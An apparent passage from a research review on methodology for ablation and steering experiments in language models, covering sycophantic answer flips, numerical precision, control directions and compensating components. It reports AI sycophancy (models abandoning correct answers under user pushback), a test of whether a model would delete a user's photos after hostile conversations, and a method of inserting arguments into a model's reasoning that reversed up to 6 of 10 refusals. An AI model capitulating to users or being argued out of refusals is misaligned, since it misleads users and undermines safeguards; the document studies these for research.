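The simplest way to grade a reply is to search it for the correct answer. This fails when the model writes something like "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which contains the correct answer but rejects it. In the earlier study, using a model to grade replies instead raised the measured capitulation rate by about 18 percentage points in Qwen-1.5B and 24 in Llama-1B.

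Judges also make errors. One version of the grading code searched for the verdict "CORRECT" and also found it inside "INCORRECT", so a model with 1.5 billion parameters appeared to answer every question correctly. The researchers caught the bug because the result was implausible. In the newer study, the judge agreed with one of the authors on 162 of 200 exchanges. It marked 14 correct answers as incorrect and made the opposite mistake 6 times, so the reported flip rates are probably somewhat high. The judge's error rate of about one in five is much larger than the 4.8-point effect, but the same judge graded replies with and without the ablation, so its errors bias the comparison only if the ablation changes the kind of reply it has to grade.

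Abandonments need to be counted separately from flips. If an ablation made a model say "I'm not sure" where it used to say "Saturn", flips would fall, but the user still wouldn't get the correct answer, "Jupiter". In Qwen-7B, abandonments fell from 2.0% to 1.5%, so most of the flips that the ablation removed became holds.

Counting flips and abandonments together can reverse a result. When Aamir and Bin Adil counted only flips in Qwen-1.5B, plain doubt was more effective than distress, with an odds ratio of 0.41 for distress over doubt. When they added abandonments, the ratio rose to 1.47, although this difference was not statistically significant. In at least half of the abandonments, the model was responding to the premise of the pushback, for example by saying that it has no friends when told that its friends disagreed, so these were not really withdrawals.

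Even a correctly graded flip may not be a response to pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven commercial models and compared each one with a copy in which they deleted the pushback and just asked again. In some conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers without any pushback. Aamir and Bin Adil's flip rates include any such changes. Subtracting one flip rate from the other cancels them out, unless the ablation makes the model more consistent in general. Flips would then fall even if the model responded to pressure as before. Asking again without pushback, both with and without the ablation, would test this.

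### Rounding errors and broken text

The float32 number format keeps about seven significant digits, while bfloat16 and float16 keep only two or three. When Aamir and Bin Adil repeated a float32 run in the smaller formats, 11.6% of the labels changed in bfloat16 and 10.4% in float16. They therefore ran everything in float32, even though it takes twice the memory.

Such small errors can change a whole reply because the model writes one token at a time. In greedy decoding, it always chooses the most probable token. If two are almost tied, rounding determines which one it chooses, and the text then continues from a different word. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared bfloat16 with float16 on six models and found that between 49% and 100% of outputs differed. Changing the format also changed whether Qwen2.5-3B's final answer was correct on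 19% of the maths problems they gave it. In 30 of the 59 diverged outputs they examined from a smaller model, the top two tokens were exactly tied at the point of divergence. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that hardware and batch size can have similar effects, and recommends float32.

One label in ten can change without moving the flip rate, if half the changes turn holds into flips and half do the opposite. Numerical precision poses the greatest risk when the two runs being compared use different formats. Within one format, rounding mainly adds noise, but an ablation also changes the numbers and will tip some near-ties, so counting every changed reply can exaggerate the ablation's effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) counts changes this way and reports that removing a truth direction changed the model's behaviour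 on 18.1% of statements. Near-ties probably explain little of that figure, because removing random features changed it on only 0.7%.

The software used for ablation can also affect the output. Ablation requires hooks, which are pieces of code that can change the activation at a chosen point inside the model. When Aamir and Bin Adil generated text from Llama-8B with software that supports hooks, 13% of the exchanges degenerated into repetition, compared with fewer than 1% when they ran the same weights in their usual software. The comparison is still fair, because they used the hooked software both with and without the ablation and found 94 degenerate exchanges each time. The repetition does not explain the null result either. If those exchanges could not respond to the ablation, an effect of 4.8 points would shrink only to about 4.2, still well outside the interval. But they tested the ablation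 on a model that behaved differently from the one in their other experiments.

An intervention can lower the flip rate by breaking the text, without making the model less sycophantic. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering the residual stream or the MLP blocks sometimes reduced sycophantic flips but often degraded the output. Steering several MLP layers produced text such as "Einstein, but Einstein...". Such a reply contains no wrong answer, so a careless grader could count it as a hold.

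### Floors and ceilings

An ablation cannot lower a rate that is already zero, and it can make a very confident model much less confident without changing its answer. Huang (2026) shows both problems in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, using GPT-2 small, an early language model. In one task, the model saw four words followed by the first three again and had to supply the fourth, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. The other task was simple addition, and the model never gave the right answer.

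Huang measured the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, because accuracy could miss the effect of removing a head. Accuracy on the addition task could not get worse whichever head Huang removed, and on the copying task it could fall only if another word became the most probable. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the probability by about two thirds. If the correct word drops from 0.9 to 0.6, it is still the most probable word, so accuracy does not change.

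*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measures sycophancy on a graded scale, by how far the model's preference between stored answers shifts. Replacing the amount along one direction removed 30% of the shift, and replacing the complete state at that point removed 81%. The 81% is a useful reference for the 30% because it measures how much of the behaviour an intervention at that point can affect.

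The choice of questions matters for the same reason. Huang and Zhang used short moral stories instead of trivia, and measured how uncertain each model was about a story by asking for its verdict many times. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the models changed their verdicts about 40 percentage points more often on the most uncertain stories than on those where they had always given the same verdict. An ablation tested mainly on questions the model answers consistently could therefore seem to have little effect, because few answers were likely to change anyway.

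A ceiling effect can also be mistaken for a property of the model. Reblitz-Richardson describes an experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in text before it answers. Starting this reasoning with an inserted argument that the request was acceptable reversed none of seven refusals, which suggested that arguments could not stop the model from refusing. But the model was already refusing these requests firmly, and zero out of seven is compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 43%. When the experiment used progressively stronger arguments, the strongest reversed 6 out of 10 refusals.

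### Ablating the wrong thing

The intervention may be faulty, and the software rarely gives a warning. Huang found an example in existing code for ablating attention heads. An attention block places the outputs of its heads side by side, multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them, and adds the result to the residual stream. The code set a slice of the result to zero after the mixing, when a slice no longer corresponds to a single head.

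If two heads output one number each, $a$ and $b$, the matrix might produce $(a+b,\ a-b)$. Removing the first head should give $(b,\ -b)$. Setting the first number of the matrix's output to zero instead gives $(0,\ a-b)$, which still contains $a$ and has lost $b$'s contribution to the first number.

The faulty code produced plausible effects for all 144 heads, but their correlation with the correct effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In a second model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. Huang proposes testing the hook before running the experiment, by checking that it zeroes the intended head's output and leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged.

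Another simple test is to confirm that different prompts produce different activations. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that this test revealed that the software had failed to load one of the attention weights in a version of the model OLMo-3. The last activation was identical for every prompt, so any direction computed from it would have been meaningless.

### Reading a null result

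When an ablation seems to do nothing, the confidence interval shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends reporting the tightest bound the data support, which at the usual 5% level is the size of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. This bound is about 4.3 points for Llama-8B and about 5.5 for Qwen-1.5B, so the data rule out an effect as large as Qwen-7B's 4.8 points in Llama-8B but not in Qwen-1.5B. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead sets a range of effects too small to matter before the experiment, then checks whether the whole interval lies within it.

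A narrow interval is uninformative if the removal failed or if there was no behaviour to remove. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) addressed both problems in *The Pain Axis*. They computed a difference-of-means direction for pain in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters by contrasting sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, anger, pleasant sensations and other comparisons. Adding the direction made the models write about worthlessness and failure. They then removed the direction to see whether the models would respond differently to hostile users.

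Their main method edits the weights. It replaces every matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$\mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{W} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{W},$$

so that no component can write along the direction. To check that this worked, they measured the activation's dot product with the removed direction at every layer while the model was writing. It was zero throughout. They also tried subtracting directions while the model ran, and this often failed the check. When they used a different direction at each layer, for example, the dot product fell by only about 40%. Unchanged behaviour after such a partial removal says little, and they rightly put more trust in the edits that passed. Even a dot product of zero confirms only that the direction is gone, since the information may survive elsewhere in the activation.

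Tagliabue and colleagues tested the edited models on 100 conversations in which users insulted, dismissed or manipulated them. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before the edit. The unedited models had shown no distress, and mostly agreed with the user or said that an AI has no feelings. The researchers therefore conclude only that removing the pain direction does not change this baseline, not that the direction has no function. In another experiment, they let an unedited model choose, after hostile conversations, whether to press a button that would delete the user's photos. It never pressed the button in 560 trials, so no ablation could have made that choice rarer.

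The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which sometimes responded to hostility as if it were a joke after the edit. Told "You think nothing. You feel nothing," it replied, "That's a good one!" No such replies occurred in the 100 conversations before the edit, or after removing a random, fear or negative-emotion direction. Removing one version of the pain direction produced 6, removing another produced 17, and removing both produced 26. The effect is too large and consistent to be sampling noise, but it is a misreading of the user rather than a reduction in distress, and measuring only the rate of distressed replies would not have revealed it.

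## Random directions and other control directions

If ablating a direction weakens a behaviour, this is evidence that the behaviour depends on that particular direction only if ablating other directions doesn't weaken it as much. Most researchers compare the fitted direction with a random one. They create a vector with as many entries as the activation, draw each entry at random from a normal distribution, and divide the vector by its length, which makes every direction equally likely.

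### How much a random direction removes

A random direction captures very little of any activation. Take an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ entries and a set of $d$ directions at right angles to one another. The squared components of $\mathbf{x}$ along these directions add up to its squared length. If the set has a random orientation, no direction in it has an advantage, so each captures an equal share on average. For a random unit direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$, this means

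$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}})^2\right] = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}{d}.$$

An activation with 4,096 entries and a length of 100 has a squared length of 10,000. Ablating a random direction typically removes about 2.4 of this, because the activation's component along that direction is typically about 1.6. If the component along the fitted direction is 20, ablating that direction removes 400, over 160 times as much.

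Drawing more random directions wouldn't realistically produce a component as large as 20. Components along random directions are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.6, so 20 is nearly 13 standard deviations out. Ablating a direction can therefore have a larger effect than ablating every random direction drawn, just because activations have a large component along it. For example, Dang and Ngo found that last-layer activations share a large common part. Ablating the direction of that part would change every activation a great deal, even if it had nothing to do with the behaviour.

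The gap is smaller in narrow models. In a model whose activations have 128 entries, the component along a random direction is typically about 9% of the activation's length. The gap also shrinks when researchers delete many directions together, because deleting 100 random directions from a 128-entry activation removes 78% of its squared length on average.

In a large model, ablating a plain random direction mainly tests the experimental setup. It uses the same hook at the same layers and tokens, so it would show whether the code itself changes the behaviour or whether any small perturbation does. An experiment must pass this test, but passing is only weak evidence that the chosen direction carries the behaviour.

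### An experiment with three arms

Jalal-Kamali used a random direction in this way to study clarifying questions in Llama-3.3-70B. After a direction was fitted on 50 requests, the model answered 50 other requests with no ablation, with the fitted direction ablated at all 80 layers, and with a random direction ablated at the same layers. The two sets of requests then swapped roles, so each request was used once for fitting and once for testing.

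| Ablation | Clarifying questions, test half A (of 50) | Clarifying questions, test half B (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction | 19 | 23 |

Every arm uses the same requests, so a paired test is appropriate. McNemar's exact test uses only the requests on which the outcome changed. If the ablation made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. In half B, ablating the fitted direction removed 18 clarifying questions and added none, for a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^{18}$, or 0.0000076. In half A, it removed 14 and added 2, for a p-value of 0.004.

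These tests compare ablating the fitted direction with no ablation. To show that the effect is specific to that direction, we also need to compare it with the random direction, and Jalal-Kamali's counts allow this. In half B, ablating the random direction changed no outcomes, so the comparison is again 18 to 0. In half A, it changed four outcomes. Even if these four overlap with the changes from ablating the fitted direction in the least favourable way, the comparison is 15 to 5, with a p-value of 0.04. The fitted direction therefore had a larger effect than the random one in both halves.

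The random ablation also changed the wording of 42 replies in one half and 44 in the other. Jalal-Kamali takes this as evidence that the ablation was not inert, but under greedy decoding almost any change to the activations changes some wording, and even a different number format can. This Llama model has 8,192 numbers per activation, so a random direction typically accounts for about 1.1% of an activation's length. At layer 40, where the median length is 12.1, ablating a random direction therefore typically removes a component of length about 0.13.

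The "equal norm" of Jalal-Kamali's random direction does not ensure that both ablations remove the same amount. Both directions have length one by definition, and the amount removed depends on the activation's component along each direction. The experiment makes it very unlikely that the hook or chance variation caused the drop, but it does not show whether ablating another direction with an equally large component would have had the same effect.

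### Equal lengths, unequal disturbance

Lengths are easy to match in activation addition because the researcher chooses the added vector's length. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* compares each fitted vector with five random vectors of the same length, using the same five for every question. Which random vector was used as the baseline made little difference. In one condition, the fitted vector's standardised effect was between 4.84 and 5.06 across the five baselines. Itai and colleagues report that random vectors had no effect on how often a model declined to answer.

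Vectors of equal length need not disturb the model equally. Models tend to damp small pushes in arbitrary directions, perhaps because they have to work despite interference between the many concepts they represent. A random push has to be much larger than a push along a difference of means, such as the one between English and Mandarin text, to change the later layers. If a random vector has no effect, the model may be damping random vectors of that length. The model is then sensitive to the fitted direction, but that direction's effect on the behaviour could still be part of a much broader disturbance.

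Large random vectors change behaviour, including behaviour that matters for safety. For example, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories written by an OLMo model towards and away from social events. A random vector lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one high strength, and by 7.8 points at twice that strength.

At the lower of these two strengths, steering towards social events had a larger effect than steering away once the general disturbance was taken out. Compared with the random vector, steering towards social events raised the measure by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes were +17.1 and −24.4, which makes steering away appear to work better.

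Ablation studies have the same problem, because most of them try to make a behaviour rarer. If any large disturbance makes it rarer, some of the drop after an ablation is not specific to the chosen direction. The paper acknowledges that its single random vector gives only limited evidence about the effects of other directions.

### Matching what the ablation disturbs

Several controls are stricter than a plain random direction. Each matches the fitted direction in some respect, and so rules out a different explanation of the fitted direction's effect.

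| The control has the same | If only the fitted direction works, the cause is unlikely to be |
|---|---|
| length of change to the activation | the size of the edit |
| variance along the direction | the amount of variation deleted |
| effect on unrelated outputs | general disruption of the model |
| examples and procedure, with shuffled labels | a property of any direction built from those examples |
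| construction, but for a rival concept | something that all such concepts share |

Matching the length of the change is awkward in an ablation. The activation in the earlier example has a component of only 1.6 along a typical random direction, so an ablation can't remove 20 from it. A researcher can subtract the fitted direction's amount along the random direction anyway:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

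If the component along $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ was 1.6, it is now −18.4. This control moves the activation as far as the fitted ablation does, but it introduces an unusual value instead of removing a component, so it is closer to steering with a random vector.

Another control is to ablate directions along which activations already vary a lot. Jiang ablated random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. In a wide model, an ordinary random direction would rarely have enough variance, so this selection must favour directions along which activations vary most. In all 32 combinations that Jiang tested, ablating these directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.4% of the gap between normal accuracy and chance. Ablating the probe direction in the bracket Transformer lowered it by close to a third of that gap, so the amount of variation deleted can't explain the loss.

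Ablating a direction also removes the mean activation along it, which variance does not measure. If activations range from 49 to 51 along one direction and from −1 to 1 along another, the variance can be the same, but setting both components to zero moves the activations about 50 units along the first direction and at most 1 unit along the second. Adding the mean back after the ablation would remove this difference.

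A random baseline also helps interpret null results. Most of Jiang's probe directions accounted for tens of times as much of the variation in activations as a random direction did. In the pretrained Mamba on the parity task, the probe direction accounted for no more than a random one on average, and never more than 2.4 times as much. Ablating it reduced performance by 0.02%, but this is little evidence about whether the model uses parity, because the ablation removed almost nothing. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the probe direction accounts for less than three times as much variation as a random one.

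### Equal disruption of unrelated outputs

Researchers can match disruption more directly by running the model on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, with and without each vector, and computing the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. They then rescale each random vector until its average divergence equals the fitted vector's. If the model damps random vectors, they have to be longer than the fitted vector to produce the same disruption.

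Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared a difference-of-means vector that steers Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy with 320 random directions of matched divergence. The fitted vector raised the model's score for the non-sycophantic answer, relative to the sycophantic one, by 4.23. None of the random directions reached 4.23, but their average effect was 1.12, or 26.5% of the fitted vector's. So about a quarter of the apparent success could come from disturbing the model by the same amount in almost any direction.

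*How Far Can You Steer?* ran a broader comparison on four models and seven behaviours. It used validation data to choose 109 combinations of layer and strength before testing them, then drew 20 control directions of each type for every combination. The fitted vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average.

| Control | Average gain | Share of combinations where the fitted vector beats the control's 97.5th percentile |
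|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Random, equal divergence on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84% |
| Shuffled labels, equal length | 0.001 | 72% |

The averages are misleading because they make all three controls look equally weak. A random vector is as likely to push the answer one way as the other, so strong effects in opposite directions cancel. The last column shows how often the controls came close to the fitted vector. By that measure, matching the divergence makes the test harder than matching the length, and shuffled labels make it harder still. Matching the divergence succeeded for 94.7% of the random directions overall, but only 82% in the Mistral model.

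### Shuffled labels

A random direction from a normal distribution differs from a fitted one in another respect, because it doesn't come from real activations. Perhaps any direction built from activations on these prompts would change the behaviour. To test this, researchers keep the contrast set and the whole procedure but swap the labels in each pair with probability one half. A swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so the shuffled direction is

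$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{shuf}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the difference within pair $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is 1 or −1 at random.

This control can fail because the shuffled direction may resemble the original. In the four-point example, the differences within the pairs were $(3,2,0)$ and $(3,6,0)$, and the mean difference was $(3,4,0)$. Swapping the labels in the second pair changes the mean difference to the average of $(3,2,0)$ and $(-3,-6,0)$, which is $(0,-2,0)$. The cosine between this shuffled direction and the original is −0.8.

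Luo and colleagues found the same overlap with 128 pairs. A quarter of their 320 shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the fitted direction, whereas the cosines for random directions stayed within a few hundredths of zero. Four shuffled directions, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80, had a larger effect than the fitted direction. By the strict threshold they had preregistered, the fitted direction passed the comparison with random directions but failed the one with shuffled labels.

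This failure is weak evidence against the fitted vector, because its closest competitors were near copies of it. The problem would be worse for an ablation, because reversing a direction's sign doesn't change the ablation. A cosine of −0.8 is therefore as close a match as one of 0.8. Shuffling is equally likely to produce a direction and its reverse, so about half of the 320 directions would have an absolute cosine above 0.5 with the fitted one.

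One might expect the overlap to disappear as the number of pairs grows. The average of the shuffled differences does get shorter, but its part along the fitted direction and its total length shrink at the same rate, so the cosine stays about as large. Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the standard deviation of the cosine:

$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert^2}}$$

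This is roughly the fraction of a typical pair difference that lies along the fitted direction. For the sycophancy vector, it was 0.606, and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation in simulated shuffles ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

The formula implies that shuffling becomes less useful as a control the more consistently the pairs isolate one concept. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, $A$ would be 1, and every shuffled direction would be the fitted direction or its reverse. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines of the shuffled directions along with the result, which takes almost no extra computation.

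Reversing exactly half of the pairs should help, because whatever all the pairs share then cancels out. Luo and colleagues did this in a later test of a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. They reversed eight pairs in every block of 16 and used 999 control directions of each type. The vector passed every comparison in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so a direction with a strong, specific effect can meet this strict standard.

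Luo and colleagues pooled their sycophancy controls and sorted them by cosine with the fitted direction. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the fitted direction's effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. The controls differ in more than their cosines, so these figures are only descriptive, but they suggest that a wide range of directions would work nearly as well as the fitted one. So even if the fitted direction has a larger effect than random directions, whose cosines with it are all close to zero, that does not show it is the exact direction the model uses.

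### Directions for rival concepts

A model might also respond to any meaningful direction, regardless of concept. The appropriate control for this is a direction built the same way for a different concept. The rejected direction in the capitulation study also came from real examples, but it belonged to a different model.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows how much the choice of control direction can matter. It tested function vectors, each meant to make a model carry out a particular task. In Llama, the vector for the right task had an effect of 0.824, while four other directions of equal length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, which was larger than a random direction's 0.175 but smaller than the effects of three non-random comparison directions, which were between 0.612 and 0.665. The comparison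 with the random direction alone would usually pass as evidence of specificity.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, compared several controls on the same examples. Qwen3.6-27B received a passage in one of 20 languages and a table that assigned letters to four languages, and had to give the letter for the passage's language. Mazaheri then replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those copied from a run on a passage in another language. This often made the model answer with the letter its own table assigned to that other language. If one direction carries the identity of the language, deleting that direction from the copied activations should make this switch less common.

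The directions came from how each layer's activations affect the score of a language's name, not from a difference of means, but the controls work the same way. The table gives the results at layer 39 as ranges over three ways of pairing the runs.

| Direction deleted | Drop in switched answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Language of the copied run | 11.3 to 19.3 |
| The same, without its overlap with the 19 other languages | 12.7 to 21.3 |
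| Random, with equal length removed | −1.3 to 0.7 |
| Rival languages, one at a time (average drop) | −1.7 to 1.5 |
| Most damaging single rival | 1.4 to 4.2 |

The rival languages are a demanding control because the language directions overlap, with an average cosine of 0.50, so deleting a rival's direction also removes part of the copied language's direction. Deleting the rivals' directions one at a time still had no effect on average, while deleting only the part of the copied language's direction that no rival shares had the full effect. The switched answers therefore depend only partly on something specific to the copied language, since at least half of them remained after the deletion.

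In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested whether a model would correct a falsehood after they removed the direction for the false word. They used 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B, a model trained mostly on Italian and English, had accepted a falsehood. Most of these prompts took the falsehood for granted, for example by asking about the population of "London, capital of France". They deleted one direction at every token in layers 19 to 29.

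| Direction deleted | Answers corrected (of 25) | Outputs changed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 | 22 |
| True word | 0 | 12 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |

The paired comparison with the random direction is 11 to 0 (p = 0.001). Deleting the false word's direction also made three answers worse. Davide and Collovà argue that deleting the true word's direction disturbs the model about as much as deleting the false word's, so disturbance can't explain the corrections. But deleting the true word's direction changed only about half as many outputs. It also could hardly have produced a correction, because it removes the word that a correction needs. In a separate check, it removed the true answer from 99 of the 116 replies that had contained it. The direction for another wrong word would have been a fairer control.

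The result is still fairly convincing, because general damage rarely makes a model produce a specific correct answer. Capitulation is harder to test, because a damaged model can appear to hold firm, so the conclusion depends more on the controls.

A direction that outperforms every control direction may still have the wrong label. Luo and colleagues tested their sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, each with a user who was wrong and a user who was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vectors always raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three of the four cases they lowered it when the user was right. The vectors seem to make the model oppose the user, which looks like honesty only when the user is wrong. Testing prompts in which the user was right revealed this problem, which testing more control directions would not have done.

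### How many random directions are enough

Suppose that the fitted direction were no better than a random one. It and $N$ random directions would then be $N+1$ directions in random order, each equally likely to have the largest effect. If $b$ of the random directions do at least as well as the fitted one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}.$$

With one random direction, $p$ cannot be lower than 0.5, however large the difference in effect. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random directions, and with exactly 19, all of them must have a smaller effect than the fitted direction.

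| Study | Random directions per comparison | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Jalal-Kamali | 1 | 0.5 |
| Davide and Collovà | 1 | 0.5 |
| *What Does Activation Steering Control?* | 5 | 0.17 |
| *How Far Can You Steer?* | 20 | 0.048 |
| Luo and colleagues | 320 | 0.003 |

Jalal-Kamali's p-value of 0.0000076 is compatible with the 0.5 in this table because the two measure different things. McNemar's test measures whether the result would hold for other requests with the same direction, while the formula above tests whether another direction would have done as well on the same requests. A claim of specificity needs evidence of both kinds. For the probe, Jalal-Kamali ran 200 repetitions with shuffled labels. The probe's accuracy beat all of them, giving a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. The ablation had only one random direction in each half.

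A few random directions can be enough if one assumes that further draws would give similar results. The five random vectors in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* gave almost identical results, so a sixth would probably not have changed the conclusion. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the random directions averaged 1.12, but one in twenty exceeded 2.35, so a single draw could have given a misleading baseline.

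Testing several hypotheses requires more draws. Luo and colleagues first tried 100 directions of each type. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, and correcting for three types of control tripled it to about 0.03. The test could not have reached their threshold of 0.01, so they raised the number of directions to 320. *How Far Can You Steer?* has 109 combinations, and a simple correction for that many tests would require 2,179 draws for each, so the paper treats its 20 draws as descriptive evidence.

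Drawing more random directions doesn't fix a poorly chosen control. If random directions remove 1/160 as much as the fitted one, a tiny p-value shows only that the fitted direction isn't a typical random direction, which was already clear.

### Comparing the best of many candidates

Researchers often choose a direction because it had the largest effect among many candidates, such as 160 combinations of layer and position. Comparing the chosen direction with one random direction is unfair, because even if all 160 candidates were no better than random, the best of them would have a larger effect 160 times out of 161. A fairer comparison is with the best of 160 random directions, which the chosen direction would in that case beat only half the time.

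Testing the winning direction on new examples removes only the part of its advantage that came from luck. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, that part was very small, as the average gain was 0.125 on validation data and 0.124 on test data. But directions also differ in their real effects, so choosing the best of many random directions would find one with an unusually large real effect. That effect would also appear on new examples, even though the labels had contributed nothing to finding it.

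The random directions should therefore go through the same selection. *How Far Can You Steer?* instead chose the layer and strength that suited the fitted vector, then tested the controls only at that layer, though another might have suited them better. In an experiment with probes, Mazaheri measured how much selection alone can add to accuracy. With the language labels shuffled, choosing the best layer by the usual rule gave 9% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The real probes scored between 57.5% and 80.8%, so selection could not explain their success, but it would matter a great deal for a weaker result.

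Taking the best of 160 independent random directions can be too strict, because candidates from neighbouring layers resemble one another and don't amount to 160 separate attempts. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels keeps these similarities:

1. Shuffle the labels in the contrast set, reversing exactly half of the pairs.
2. Compute a candidate direction at every layer and position.
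3. Choose one by the same rule as for the real direction.
4. Ablate it on the test examples and record the change in behaviour.

Nineteen repetitions are enough for a p-value of 0.05, but testing 160 candidates in each takes 3,040 validation tests. The researcher should also report how similar each chosen direction is to the real one, since a shuffled direction that nearly reproduces it is a poor control.

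## Components that suppress the behaviour or compensate for a removal

A control direction lets a researcher compare the outcomes of two ablations, but it doesn't show how the rest of the model responded to them. Later components compute their outputs from the changed activations. Some of these components may normally suppress the behaviour, and they may suppress it less once the ablation has weakened it. The behaviour then changes by less than the deleted part of the activations was contributing.

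### Dividing a direction's total among components

The activation at any layer is a sum, so its dot product with a direction is a sum too. If $\mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_n$ are the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, then

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{c}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

Each term is the amount that one component writes along the direction. It is positive if the component promotes the direction and negative if the component suppresses it.

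Suppose two heads write +6 and +3 along a capitulation direction, and a later neuron reads their sum and writes −4/9 of it along the same direction. The neuron writes −4, so the total is 5. Without the first head, the neuron reads only 3 and writes −1.33, so the total is 1.67. Removing the head that wrote 6 therefore lowers the total by only 3.33.

| Removed | Neuron writes | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
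| Nothing | −4 | 5 | |
| First head | −1.33 | 1.67 | −3.33 |
| Second head | −2.67 | 3.33 | −1.67 |
| Neuron | | 9 | +4 |
| The direction, at every layer | | 0 | −5 |

The missing 2.67 is the change in the neuron's output, from −4 to −1.33. The neuron follows the same rule in every row. It doesn't detect the damage or take over the missing head's function, although someone who saw only the 3.33 might think another component had taken over.

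Researchers usually split a token's logit in this way, rather than the projection onto a mean-difference direction. The logit is the model's score for a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Apart from a final normalisation, it is the dot product of the last activation with a direction for that token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call a component's term in this sum its direct effect. They measure self-repair, or compensation, as the change in the logit after an ablation minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same formula gives 2.67 for the first head in the table.

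The split shows what each component writes, but not where the component got its information. A head that writes nothing along the direction may still matter, because a component that promotes the behaviour may depend on that head's output.

### Components that write against an answer

Attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small mainly suppresses repetition. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier components push the model towards repeating "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that for 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

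This explained why earlier studies, which used narrow tasks, had found heads that consistently favoured the wrong answer. In one task, the model reads that John and Mary went shopping and that Mary then gave some milk to somebody, and has to name that person. The right answer, John, already appears in the sentence, so a head that suppresses copying makes the model less likely to give it. On ordinary text the same head improves the model's predictions, so whether it looks harmful or helpful depends on the test prompts.

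*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) reports a larger group of opposing heads. Wang gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and a fifth pair to label. One rule gives A when the numbers add up to more than 7. Wang looked for heads that respond to the labels in the examples, and sorted them into writers, which support the correct label, and cancellers, which suppress it. Keeping these roles fixed, Wang then set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts and measured the change in the log probability of the correct label relative to the other one.

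| Rules and model size | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |

The modular rules depend on whether the sum is divisible by some number, and the hierarchical rules depend mostly on whether a number or the sum exceeds a limit. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations of rules and model, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the first row, the two groups balance so closely that removing both would have shown no effect on the log probabilities.

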